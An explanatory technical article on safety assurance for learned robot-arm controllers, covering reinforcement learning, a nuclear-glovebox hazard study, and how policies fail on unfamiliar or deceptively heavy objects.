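# Safety assurance of reinforcement-learning controllers for robot arms

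## How a learned controller moves a robot arm

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links joined by motors, with a gripper or tool at the end. In a conventional factory cell, an engineer programs the arm's path in advance and the arm repeats it. The core of a learned controller is a policy, which replaces the programmed path with a function that turns camera images and joint readings into motion commands many times a second. A training algorithm sets the numbers inside that function. In reinforcement learning, it does this by trial and error. An arm, usually simulated, repeatedly attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the results, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high scores become more frequent.

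A robot arm with a learned controller can pick up parts that lie somewhere different each time, which an arm following a fixed path cannot do. It can also move too fast, grip badly or handle the wrong object even when every command it receives looks normal. Safety assurance means tracing how these failures happen, limiting the harm, and collecting the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

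### One control cycle

In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained policies that use a wrist camera to pick up a small red block with a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint research arm. Their controller repeats its cycle every 40 milliseconds.

The cycle starts with a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels. Sensors in the arm add the angle and speed of each joint, the height of the hand and whether the gripper holds anything, and the software appends the previous command. None of these readings gives the position of the block, so the controller has to estimate it from the image. Some arms use a separate program to estimate the object's position and orientation. Azimi and colleagues use the policy itself, a neural network whose first layers compress the image into a short list of numbers. That list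 and the joint readings together serve as the estimated state, although engineers cannot identify which number in the list represents the block's position.

The remaining layers turn the estimate into eight numbers between −1 and 1. In the version that worked best, the first seven are target velocities for the joints and the eighth controls the gripper, which closes below −0.2, opens at 0.9 or above, and otherwise stays as it was. Ordinary software outside the network then multiplies the seven velocities by a constant, so the highest joint velocity the policy can command depends on that constant. For picking, it was 1.0 in simulation and 0.20 on the real arm, so the same network output commanded one fifth of the simulated speed.

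A low-level motor controller then compares the target velocity $v'$ of each joint with the measured velocity $v$ and computes a torque roughly proportional to the difference, $\tau = K_v (v' - v)$, with a correction for the forces that the arm's own motion creates. The arm's electronics convert this torque into motor current, which turns the joints. The camera then takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

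Designs differ in what the policy's commands specify. The controller in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) commands small changes in the hand's position and orientation, which a geometric calculation, inverse kinematics, converts into joint movements. Designs also differ in timing, and the motor controller often runs much faster than the policy. In *Compliance for Free* (2026), the policy computes new commands about ten times a second, while the motor controller runs a thousand times a second. The faster controller makes motion smooth and accurate, but it has no information about the task, so it will track a bad target just as precisely.

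### State, action, policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, the *state* $s_t$ is the full situation at step $t$: the pose and speed of the arm, and the position, shape and weight of every object. The policy receives an *observation*, such as the image and joint readings above, which rarely captures the full state and may omit information that matters for safety, such as the weight of a closed container. The *action* $a_t$ is the command at that step. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy $\pi$ as a mapping from states to probability distributions over actions. The arm needs this randomness to try different actions during training, but engineers often switch it off afterwards.

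The *reward* $r_t$ is the score for a single step. Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, used a very plain one for a simulated arm that assembles pegs, gears, nuts and connectors. The arm earns 1 when the part comes within a millimetre of its assembled position and nothing before that, and it pays a small charge at every step for large actions, fast joints and high torques. What the training algorithm tries to raise is the *expected return*, the average total of these rewards over a whole attempt:

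$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $T$ is the maximum number of steps in an attempt, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 25 steps a second, a reward four seconds from now is multiplied by about 0.37, so the policy gains by finishing quickly. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over starting positions, chance in the physics and the policy's random choices.

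That average is a poor guide to safety. If the reward is 1 for a finished job and 0 otherwise, ignoring the discount, a policy that finishes 999 jobs in a thousand and swings into the operator's space on the other one scores higher than a policy that finishes 990 and never leaves its own space. More generally, Imrie and colleagues note that maximising expected return takes no account of the safety of the decisions along the way unless the designers add something that does.

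### Training in a simulator

At the start of training, the policy's actions are close to random, and a real arm that moves at random breaks things. Training on a real arm is also slow. Imrie and colleagues say simulation is so central to the field because real trial and error is costly and risky. In *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) built a simulated copy of their test arm because learning needs so many observations. The test arm stood in for arms that would work inside sealed nuclear gloveboxes.

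A simulator computes how the joints, the gripper and the objects would move under each command, and it can run many copies of the scene at once. Azimi and colleagues ran 1,024. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than the policy usually does from the same situation. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also limits how much the policy can gain in one update by moving far from its previous version. This keeps a lucky batch from undoing what the policy learned from earlier ones.

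The simulated camera, friction and motors never match the real ones exactly. Azimi and colleagues therefore varied the lighting, camera position, table texture, sensor noise and joint stiffness during training so that the policy would not depend on one exact setting. This technique is called domain randomisation. They then copied the finished network to the real arm with no further training. The joint-velocity policy lifted the block in 12 out of 12 trials, with a median time of 3.58 seconds. This result comes from the better of two candidate policies, and 12 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in five. A policy that encoded the action differently was nearly perfect in simulation but failed all 12 real trials.

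### Three kinds of learned policy

Azimi's and Zhang's policies learned by reinforcement learning *from scratch*, starting with random behaviour and no examples of the task done well. In simulation, one policy from Zhang and colleagues reached 98.2% success across 20 assembly tasks, some with parts only four millimetres wide.

An *imitation* policy learns from recordings instead of a reward. A person steers the arm through the task many times, and training adjusts the network until its output matches what the person did in each recorded situation. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), this method has produced the most compelling results in general-purpose manipulation so far. The most capable imitation policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. The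 recordings leave a safety gap because people demonstrate the task going well. As *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out, collisions, slips and dropped objects rarely appear in them, and nothing in the training marks one motion as riskier than another.

A *fine-tuned* policy learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *π_RL* that developers add the second stage because good demonstrations are laborious and expensive to collect, policies tend to overfit to them, and the demonstrators' skill limits the policy's. Reinforcement learning lets the policy practise and find out what works. It can practise in a conventional simulator or on real robots, and *ROVE* (2026) also lists studies that use a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next.

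The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) traces reinforcement learning on real arms back to QT-Opt, a system that learned grasping from more than 580,000 real grasps. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), fine-tuning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. In *ENPIRE* (2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues had AI coding agents run the whole training process on real arms, using methods that could include imitation and reinforcement learning. Success reached 99% on tasks such as putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight tries allowed per attempt.

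Most imitation and fine-tuned policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, for each image. In Agia's notation, the policy predicts $h$ actions, the arm carries out the first $k$, and the policy then computes a new chunk from a new image. Chunks make motion more consistent and give a large network time to compute, but the arm moves on old information until the next chunk. *UniLAP* (2026) describes an arm that follows chunks of 16 steps, with each cycle taking about 3.5 seconds, and uses no new images during a chunk. If a hand enters the workspace just after an image is taken, the commanded path stays the same until the next image, and only a separate safety function could stop the arm sooner. The policy in *Compliance for Free* carries out three actions per chunk and uses a new image about ten times a second, so its arm moves without new information for only a small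 fraction of 3.5 seconds.

Because VLAs are now the most capable manipulation policies, researchers mostly test alarms and action checks on imitation and fine-tuned policies. Their results do not necessarily apply to a policy trained from scratch, which can exploit a reward that misstates the job. A pure imitation policy has no reward to exploit. Its recordings also form a fixed collection against which software can compare a new scene, whereas a from-scratch policy's experience consists of whatever situations it reached in the simulator.

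### Task failure and hazard

A task failure is a job not done, while a hazard is a state that can injure people or damage equipment. Either can occur without the other. An arm that closes its gripper on empty air and stops has failed its task but endangered nobody. An arm that sweeps at full speed through a space where an operator's hand might be has created a hazard, even if it then places the part correctly.

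Azimi and colleagues saw both patterns in a second experiment, in which the real arm had 12 seconds to push the block as far as it could. With joint-velocity commands, the arm pushed the block a median of 40 centimetres and had a median of eight collisions per trial, mostly from hitting the block's edges hard. With commands that specified small changes in the hand's pose, it pushed the block five centimetres and had a median of zero collisions.

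Shan and colleagues counted successes and hazardous events separately in 80 attempts at four tasks, in simulated scenes with randomised conditions. Their imitation policy, which also predicts video of the near future, succeeded in 78.8% of the attempts, and 27.5% of the attempts contained a hazardous event. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least five of the successful attempts were also hazardous. The rate does not estimate injuries, because the definition of a hazardous event includes not only unintended contact and a knife touching a hand but also a dropped object, which would hurt nobody in many workplaces. Still, the results show that readers cannot infer the hazard rate from the success rate, which is the number most robot papers report.

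### A command for every input

A neural network applies a fixed series of multiplications and additions to an image of the right size and outputs eight numbers. No step in that calculation can return "no answer". The policy outputs joint velocities for a familiar block, an object it never saw in training, or an image taken through a dusty lens. Those velocities are always within the legal range because the policy's outputs always lie between −1 and 1. VLAs of the type that Chen and colleagues study also produce an action whatever the camera shows. They start from random noise and refine it over a fixed number of steps until it has the form of an action chunk.

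Some policies output a measure of spread alongside the command. The policy in Azimi's experiments, for example, computes a mean and a standard deviation for each action. The spread makes the arm try variations during training, but it does not necessarily grow when the scene is unfamiliar. In the real trials, the policy ran without randomness, so the spread had no effect on the motor commands.

Reading the code does not help much either. In a hand-written controller, an inspector can find the line that stops the arm when the force exceeds a limit, and can check the limit. The program that runs a neural policy is generic and would look much the same whether the policy handles glass carefully or crushes it. The difference is in the network's weights, about a billion of them in the policy of Shan and colleagues, and no single weight corresponds to a rule. Imrie and colleagues list this opacity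 among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning where safety matters. Agia adds that opacity makes it hard to tell whether a deployed policy is still operating in conditions that its training covered well. Changes in the surroundings too small for a person to notice can take the policy outside those conditions, and it may then fail abruptly and without clear warning.

An inspector can still read the ordinary software around the network, including the constant that scales the velocities and the boundary of the permitted workspace. When one of their policies kept dragging the block towards the robot's base, Azimi and colleagues added a rule to this software that kept the hand at least 45 centimetres away from the base, rather than looking for the cause in the network's weights.

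## A hazard study of a learned arm in a nuclear glovebox

Engineers can work out what would happen if a network's commands were wrong, even if they cannot find a rule about speed in its weights. A team at the University of York did this for a reinforcement-learning arm in 2024 and 2025. Richard Hawkins led the project, called Assuring the safe use of AI-enabled autonomy in nuclear Decommissioning (AID), with Calum Imrie, Ioannis Stefanakos and Sepeedeh Shahbeigi. One row of the team's hazard tables covers an arm that moves too fast while its commands look normal.

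### Robots in gloveboxes

A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with thick gloves built into its wall, through which workers handle radioactive material. Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, has hundreds that are no longer needed, some of them 60 years old. They may contain contaminated pipework, cables and sharp objects, according to the site's announcement *RrOBO* (2025). A robot keeps workers' hands out of the box, but the contents are still unpredictable. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that people sorting this waste may meet sharp objects or more radiation than they expected, and that radiation also degrades the robot.

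Sellafield has already used a remotely operated arm in working gloveboxes. Engineers fitted it in two boxes at a demonstration facility. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Robotic arm passes glovebox test at Sellafield*, operators used it to move materials, take swabs, decontaminate surfaces and scan for radiation, and in November 2024 it began decommissioning a redundant glovebox. In AID, a policy judges how fast to move each object, which is the operator's job when an arm is controlled remotely.

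Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier safety case for a robotic glovebox in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*. The glovebox was real, with two robot arms, and was built for a project of the UK Atomic Energy Authority and its partners, but the AI system was hypothetical, so there was no trained policy to examine. They listed the decisions the system would make and looked for harm that could result if its picture of the scene was wrong. In one scenario, an arm carrying an object continues along its path although its own mounting frame is in the way. The collision could breach the sealed box, so they required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. In another, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached and spreads contamination.

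The researchers had completed about 40% of that work when they described it, and they had limited it to four uses of the robot because the full analysis would have taken too long. Both of their published scenarios depend on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to continue or whether to grasp. A learned controller also sets the velocity of each joint many times a second, and that velocity can be wrong even when the decision to move is right.

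### The York test arm

The York team built a mock glovebox around a UR16e industrial arm with a two-finger gripper. Two depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour, stand on either side of the workspace to capture as much of it as possible. An object detector locates and labels the objects in the images. The arm has to pick up objects of different types and move them to the right place. Imrie and Stefanakos also describe 3D-printed "fuel pellets" and a makeshift glass wall that the team can use to disturb the cameras' view.

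The team simulates this arrangement in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. Because they used it in training the policy, any safety argument for the policy has to cover the simulator too. Imrie and Stefanakos say this would need evidence of how accurate the physics calculations are and how closely the simulated box resembles the real one.

### From functions to signals

The first of the team's two analyses was a functional failure analysis. Analysts list the system's functions and consider what happens if each one is missing when needed, present when unwanted, or performed wrongly. For the function "grip the object", the gripper might close on empty air, close on something it should not grip, or squeeze too hard. They then record each failure's effects and severity, and the operating mode in which it could occur.

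This analysis examines the system's functions but doesn't identify which part of the controller would cause the failure. In the University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025), Stefanakos explains that its results fed into a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which follows the system's architecture. HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where teams apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow in each of a plant's pipes. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey (1999) adapted it to software under the name SHARD, which examines flows of data instead of fluids. The AID poster uses the name HAZOP and Imrie and Stefanakos use SHARD, but the two accounts are compatible because SHARD is a form of HAZOP.

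In SHARD, analysts pick one signal, record its intended behaviour and use each guideword to identify a deviation from it. For each deviation, they record possible causes, effects and any protection already in the design, then either justify accepting the design or recommend a change. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies SHARD to a robot that assists with breast screening. At the step where the robot checks whether it is ready, "commission" means that the software marks it ready when it is not. The procedure would then continue after a failed start-up. The analysts rated this a high hazard and recommended requiring several subsystems to agree before the procedure can continue. "Late" at the same step means only a wait, which they rated an annoyance.

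Pumfrey advises starting with the outputs and working backwards, because a computer can contribute to an accident only through what it outputs. For a learned arm of the kind described earlier, the outputs are joint velocities. The table below applies Pumfrey's original six guidewords to them. Only the last row corresponds to the one the AID team published; the others are illustrations.

| Guideword | Meaning for a joint-velocity command | Could simple software notice? |
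|---|---|---|
| Omission | No command arrives | Yes, with a timer |
| Commission | A command arrives when the arm should be still | Yes, if the software has a record of the operating mode |
| Early | The command to lift arrives before the gripper has closed | Yes, if the software also reads the gripper |
| Late | The command arrives after its deadline | Yes, with a timer |
| Coarse incorrect | The velocity is outside the permitted range | Yes, by comparing it with the limit |
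| Subtle incorrect | The velocity is within the range but wrong for this motion | Not from the number alone |

Pumfrey later merged the last two into a single guideword, "value", and gave detectability its own column, since a missing or late message can also go unnoticed. The AID row keeps the older wording, which suits a learned controller because it lists the hard case, a wrong value that goes undetected, separately.

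### The safety requirements

From the two analyses, the team derived a set of top-level safety requirements. Imrie and Stefanakos list them in words:

- the system classifies objects correctly and puts them in the right place;
- it handles objects safely;
- it completes its tasks reliably;
- it preserves the integrity of the glovebox and the arrangement of things inside it.

The team linked each requirement to one or more severity classes. The list mixes task failures with hazards, and in a glovebox the two are hard to separate. An arm that puts radioactive waste in the wrong container has failed its task, just like a warehouse arm that puts a part in the wrong tray, but it may also create a hazard for whoever opens the container next.

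The requirements are not yet specific enough to test. "Safe handling", for example, needs a maximum speed, force or drop rate.

The team assumed that the autonomous system is responsible for all safety, with no person to correct it and no sensors outside its boundary to help. This is demanding and sensible for a hazard study, because analysts can't dismiss a hazard by assuming that an operator would step in. The team also assumed that the objects are disentangled before the arm touches them, which is a much more convenient assumption. Old gloveboxes can contain cables, and an arm that pulls on a cable moves whatever the cable is caught on. A real deployment would need a separate analysis of the disentangling.

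### A joint that moves too fast, but plausibly

In the published row, the signal is the joint velocities and the guideword is "subtle incorrect". The deviation is that a link of the arm moves faster than intended, but still at a plausible speed. The team gives four possible causes.

One hazard is an out-of-distribution object, meaning an object unlike those the policy was trained on. Uranium dioxide fuel is about nine times as dense as common printing plastics, so a policy trained only on printed plastic pellets could meet a real pellet that looks the same but weighs far more.

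The policy may also have learnt the wrong velocities, for instance because training stopped too soon. This is a learning error, meaning that the policy performs poorly even in situations it was trained on. Alternatively, the reward function may be inaccurate. If it gives too much weight to finishing quickly and too little to a secure grip, the policy can learn to maximise the reward and still move too fast.

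The remaining cause is generalisation error, the difference between performance on training situations and expected performance on new ones. It overlaps with the first cause but is broader, because it also covers familiar types of object in combinations of position and lighting that did not occur in training.

Any of these causes can produce the fault even after an engineer has ruled out the failed hardware, coding faults, bad inputs and mistimed processes on Pumfrey's checklist for tracing causes. The engineer also cannot identify the cause from the command, because each cause can lead to the same number.

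The resulting harm depends on what the arm is holding and what it can reach. At twice the intended speed, a moving link carries four times the energy into a collision. Braking within the same distance also puts four times the force on the grip, so an object that was secure at the intended speed can slip out. In a glovebox, the result might be spilt radioactive material or, as in the scenario of Mulvana and colleagues, damage that opens the box.

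A command outside the permitted range is much easier to catch than an unsafe command within it. Suppose the software allows joint speeds of up to 1 radian per second, but a heavy, smooth object stays in the gripper only below 0.3. A command of 3 fails the range check before the arm moves. A command of 0.8 passes, and the gripper drops the object. A monitor that compares measured speed with commanded speed detects no fault, because the motor controller tracks the command accurately. The same command might be acceptable with a light, rough object, so whether it is wrong depends on information about the object that the command does not contain.

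In some designs, the range check catches almost no policy errors. The fixed scaling that Azimi and colleagues used, for example, keeps every velocity command within the permitted range, so any wrong velocity from the policy is a subtle error that the check misses.

However, whether an error is "subtle" depends on what receives the signal. In the classification that Pumfrey adopted, a subtle error is one that the recipient cannot detect. A motor controller that receives only velocities cannot detect the error, but software that also had the object's weight or a measurement of slip at the fingers might.

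### Three recommendations

The first of the row's three recommendations is to study how object properties affect the grip at different speeds, and to include those properties in training. This makes fewer objects unfamiliar and should reduce errors on new ones. But it works only as far as the policy can detect the relevant properties. Cameras do not show weight, so a policy trained on light and heavy pellets that look identical would have to move all of them slowly, or infer each pellet's weight from how the arm responds when lifting it.

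The second is to detect out-of-distribution inputs. This targets the first cause but does little about a bad reward or a learning error, both of which can produce excessive speed with a familiar object. It could also miss the heavy pellet, because the pellet's image is familiar. An alarm gives no protection unless the robot also has a fallback, such as braking to a stop. Pumfrey ranks alerts and warnings last among ways of reducing risk, below removing a hazard, making it less likely and limiting its effects.

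The third is to limit velocity for the worst-case object, the one with the lowest safe speed among all those the arm could meet in its defined use. This is the only one of the three that works whatever the cause of the error, because ordinary software can enforce the limit without information about why the policy commanded a higher speed. In the example above, a cap of 0.3 turns the command of 0.8 from a subtle error into a coarse one. However, the arm must then handle every light object no faster than the worst-case one, and somebody has to identify that object, which is difficult when the box contains decades of unsorted waste.

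None of the three corrects an inaccurate reward function. The speed limit would contain one of its effects, but the policy could still grip too hard or put objects in the wrong place.

### How far the evidence goes

The published tables are preliminary and incomplete, and the poster reports no test of the recommendations. It gives no measurements of grip at different speeds, no detection rate for unfamiliar objects, no figure for the speed limit and no estimate of how often any of the four causes occurs. Pumfrey states that SHARD sets requirements but does not provide evidence that a system meets them.

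Some evidence suggests that the method finds real problems in conventional software. In one of Pumfrey's trials, a team spent two days on an aircraft system and analysed only seven data flows, but confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described. In another, the analysis revealed a fault that the developers had found only when they tested the equipment, and it cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the comparison. A finished table may still be incomplete. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016), which applied guidewords to robots working with people, acknowledges that no single technique can find every hazard.

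The conclusions of a SHARD study hold only while the finished system matches the design the analysts examined. Retraining a learned policy can change the joint velocities without changing the signal diagram, so the row on joint velocities would need new test results after every retraining. This difficulty did not arise in Pumfrey's case studies.

Asked about tests that push a system until it fails, Imrie told a Nuclear Decommissioning Authority forum in June 2025 that they are invaluable because the data help to show that engineers understand how the system behaves. In a simple test for this row, the arm could lift heavier and smoother objects at increasing speeds until the gripper loses them.

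In the same month, Imrie and Stefanakos promised fuller assurance work within months, but the team does not appear to have published any such work for the arm. The paper that followed in July, by Imrie and colleagues, uses a wheeled delivery vehicle to illustrate the team's assurance process for reinforcement learning and proposes a physical demonstrator for the same delivery task.

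## Objects the policy was not trained on

The York team lists an unfamiliar object as one of four causes of a joint moving too fast, but at a plausible speed. Such an object can cause wrong motion in two ways. Its shape, size, colour or material can mislead perception, so the policy aims at the wrong place or picks the wrong object. It can also look familiar but differ in mass, friction, balance point or stiffness, which no image shows before contact.

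### When appearance misleads the policy

Training teaches a policy to turn images into the right motions only for objects like those in training. If every training bottle was the same size, the policy can learn to judge distance from how large the bottle looks, and it will then underestimate the distance to a bigger bottle. The arm stops short, and the fingers miss the bottle or knock it over, even though every command is within its limits.

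In *VLA²*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the look and names of objects in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. In their easy version, a black bowl became orange. In the hard version, the bowl had a blue-and-white porcelain pattern, a bottle of the Chinese liquor Moutai replaced the wine bottle, and the instructions used new names. The success rate of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, fell from 85.0% in the easy version to 32.0% in the hard one. The rate fell from 98.8% to 47.4% for a variant called OpenVLA-OFT, and from 97.2% to 60.0% for π0, another VLA.

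Much of that drop came from unfamiliar words in the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT put the porcelain bowl on the stove in 88% of attempts, but it never put the bowl on the plate when the instruction called the plate a saucer. Zhao and colleagues then added software around OpenVLA that, among other things, replaces unfamiliar names with names used in training. Success on the hard version rose to 76.2%, but it rose only to 51.2% when they left out the name replacement. A policy that receives no written instruction, such as the block-lifting policy of Azimi and colleagues, cannot fail because of an unfamiliar name.

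A policy can also pick the wrong object when every object is familiar. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, put household objects on a simulated table and instructed SmolVLA, a small VLA, to grasp one of them. In training, each object appeared in only three of the table's five regions. When they tested it in those regions, the gripper always ended within five centimetres of the right object and was holding it at the end of 44% of attempts. When they moved the object to one of its two other regions, the gripper ended near it in 2% of attempts and never held it, but grasped something in 31%. The policy had apparently learnt where each object usually lies rather than what it looks like. In a related test with objects anywhere on the table, most failures were smooth, unhesitating grasps at seemingly arbitrary places.

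Unfamiliar objects do not always cause failure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, trained a small VLA on a real Franka arm to lift a Coke can, and it succeeded in three of ten trials. With a Red Bull can, which it had not been trained on, it succeeded in five. This is a case of benign novelty, an out-of-distribution situation that the policy handles as well as it handles familiar ones, though two extra successes do not show that the new can was easier. An alarm that stopped the arm for every new can would have prevented the successful lifts.

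### When the object looks familiar

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026), in *PhyDEX*, 3D-printed three cubes designed to look identical so that policies could not tell them apart by vision. One is uniform, one has a metal insert near a corner that shifts its balance point, and one is hollow and light. For the hollow cube, the researchers also put slippery tape on the gripper's fingers. A real arm had to throw each cube into a basket beyond its reach, and each policy had 50 attempts per cube. GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia VLA that relies on cameras, succeeded in 16% of attempts with the uniform cube, 12% with the off-balance cube and 4% with the hollow cube. ForceVLA, which also receives readings from a wrist force sensor, succeeded in 58%, 56% and 40%, respectively.

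The two models differ in more than the sensor, so the gap does not measure the value of force sensing alone. In a cleaner comparison in simulation, the models received each object's true mass, balance point and friction as extra inputs. Success roughly doubled for GR00T and ForceVLA but did not improve for a third model, which rarely grasped anything. Vo and colleagues had trained the policies on 300 demonstrations of each real cube, so the cubes were not new. The task was difficult because a camera cannot show which cube the arm is holding. Throwing is an unusually sensitive task and leaves less room for error than carrying a part slowly to a tray.

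An object's stiffness can also be hidden. Huang and colleagues trained their arm to close the lid of one laptop, which it did in all ten trials. With a different laptop, whose hinge resisted differently, it closed the lid fully in three. The second laptop also differed in shape and colour, so these visible differences may have contributed to the failures.

*RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with similar results, varied 13 physical attributes at once across 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Object mass ranged from one-eighth to four times its normal value, and friction went down almost to zero. Five leading models succeeded in 77% to 93% of attempts when only appearance and layout varied, but in 32% to 44% when the physics varied as well. Planning software had already solved every scene, so the tasks were possible. However, the 13 attributes include the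 tilt of the table, the position of the camera and the damping in the robot's own joints, and the results do not show how much of the drop came from the objects.

### One heavy container, from approach to swing

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) uses a simulated milk carton that normally weighs 31.7 grams, about as much as an empty carton. Full of milk, it weighs 308.9 grams.

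The carton is sealed and opaque, so the milk inside does not change the camera image. During the approach, the policy therefore outputs the same commands as for the empty carton, and the gripper closes in the usual place.

The weight first matters during the lift. The fingers now have to support 3.0 newtons instead of 0.3, and if they hold the carton away from its balance point, the weight also twists it in the grip. The joints carry more as well. In a velocity controller like the one Azimi and colleagues used, the extra torque that holds up the milk has to come from a wider gap between a joint's target velocity $v'$ and its measured velocity $v$. For a single joint in steady motion,

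$$v = v' - \frac{\Delta m \, g \, d}{K_v}$$

where $\Delta m$ is the unexpected mass, $g$ is gravity, $d$ is the horizontal distance from the joint to the carton, and $K_v$ is the controller's gain. The arm rises more slowly than the policy commands, so the carton hangs too low. On a strong arm with a high gain the lag may be too small to notice, in which case the joint readings barely distinguish a full carton from an empty one.

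The arm then swings the full carton at a speed that suited the empty one. To start or stop the full carton in the same time, the grip has to apply about ten times the force. At the same speed, the carton also carries about ten times the energy into anything it hits. It can rotate in the fingers, fly out when the arm brakes, or catch the rim of a box it should have cleared.

A person who is told that a carton is full lifts it more carefully. Xu tested whether six VLAs do the same, using containers 8 to 25 times heavier than normal. For sealed containers, the instruction mentioned a "full carton of milk". For open ones, the camera could see coffee or soup inside. Xu then compared the first ten commands after each grasp, using the ratio

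$$R = \frac{\bar d_{OX}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{OO} + \bar d_{XX}\right)}$$

The ratio is the average difference between commands for the original container and those for the heavy one, divided by the average difference between repeated attempts with the same container. A value near 1 means the cue changed the lift no more than chance variation did.

Most values were close to 1. SmolVLA lifted a container more slowly when the instruction called it either full or empty, so it was responding to the rewording. Two other models lifted faster when they could see the contents, the opposite of what people do with heavy objects.

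The effect on success is less clear. With sealed containers, rewording the instruction caused most of the drop in success, and the added mass lowered any model's success rate by at most eight more percentage points. With open containers, one model's success rate fell from 93% to 74%, but the contents changed the image as well as the weight, and Xu ran no test with visible contents at the original weight. The experiment is stronger evidence that VLAs do not adjust their lift than that a heavy object makes them fail.

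### How a small error grows

When a carton lags and tilts, the next image changes, and the policy receives a combination of carton position, carton angle and joint readings that did not occur in training. Its next command is likely to be further off, which moves the arm into a situation even less like those in training, so the errors compound.

A simple calculation shows how much they can matter. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps. If it recovers immediately, the expected number of wrong steps is $\varepsilon T$. If it never recovers, a mistake with $k$ steps left spoils all $k$ of them, and the expected number is at most

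$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \varepsilon k = \frac{\varepsilon\, T (T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 25 steps (one second of motion for the arm of Azimi and colleagues), the first formula gives 0.25 wrong steps and the second gives 3.25. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first number and almost quadruples the second. An unfamiliar object can increase the number of wrong steps both by raising $\varepsilon$ and by making recovery less likely.

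Imitation policies are especially vulnerable to unfamiliar objects because demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes mistakes during training and is rewarded for recovering from them. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in simulation with familiar objects. When they moved the object partway through an attempt, a vision-language-action (VLA) model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning completed the task in 74.5% of attempts, compared with 28.6% for one fine-tuned on demonstrations. When the arm started in an unusual pose, the figures were 79.7% and 33.9%.

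In simulation, a policy practises recovering only from the mistakes that occur there. If all the simulated cartons are light, the policy can become very good at recovering from a missed grasp without practising with a carton heavy enough to pull the arm down.

### Reinforcement learning against demonstrations

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to compare supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning in unfamiliar conditions. Both policies started from OpenVLA and learned to put an object on a yellow plate with a simulated arm, using 16 objects and 16 table surfaces. The supervised policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by planning software. The other practised with PPO, receiving rewards of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. The tests introduced nine new objects and 16 new receptacles.

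| Simulated test | Supervised success | Reinforcement learning success |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects, yellow plate | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Two unseen objects, one to pick | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| Unseen receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Two unseen receptacles, one to use | 45.8% | 59.9% |

The reinforcement-learning policy scored higher than the supervised policy in every condition, but for different reasons. With an unseen object, the supervised policy lost 32.8 percentage points compared with its score in familiar conditions, while the reinforcement-learning policy lost 22.4, so reinforcement learning reduced the damage that novelty caused. With an unseen receptacle, the supervised policy lost 16.6 points and the reinforcement-learning policy lost 18.8, so the advantage of reinforcement learning came entirely from better performance on the familiar task.

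The supervised policy grasped the unseen object in 81.8% of attempts but finished the task in fewer than half. Many of its failures therefore came after it had found and grasped the object. In one example, it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) cites the average success in unfamiliar conditions in Liu and colleagues' study as about 0.75 for reinforcement learning and 0.55 for supervised training. Liu and colleagues do not give an overall average, but the means of their 15 tests are 0.751 and 0.546, so the citation is accurate. These averages are a poor guide to performance on new objects, however, because only two of the 15 tests involve picking up an object the arm has not seen. Most of the others change something else, such as the table, the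 image quality or the wording of the instruction.

When Poyarkov and colleagues repeated the training, reinforcement learning averaged 0.77 and supervised training 0.62. The gap was 15 points, down from about 21 in the original study, mainly because their supervised policy was better. They did not publish a separate result for unseen objects, but the scores were 0.75 and 0.60 in the group of tests that covers objects, receptacles and instructions. Most of the advantage came in the second half of the reinforcement-learning policy's training. Halfway through, it averaged 0.64, barely more than the supervised policy.

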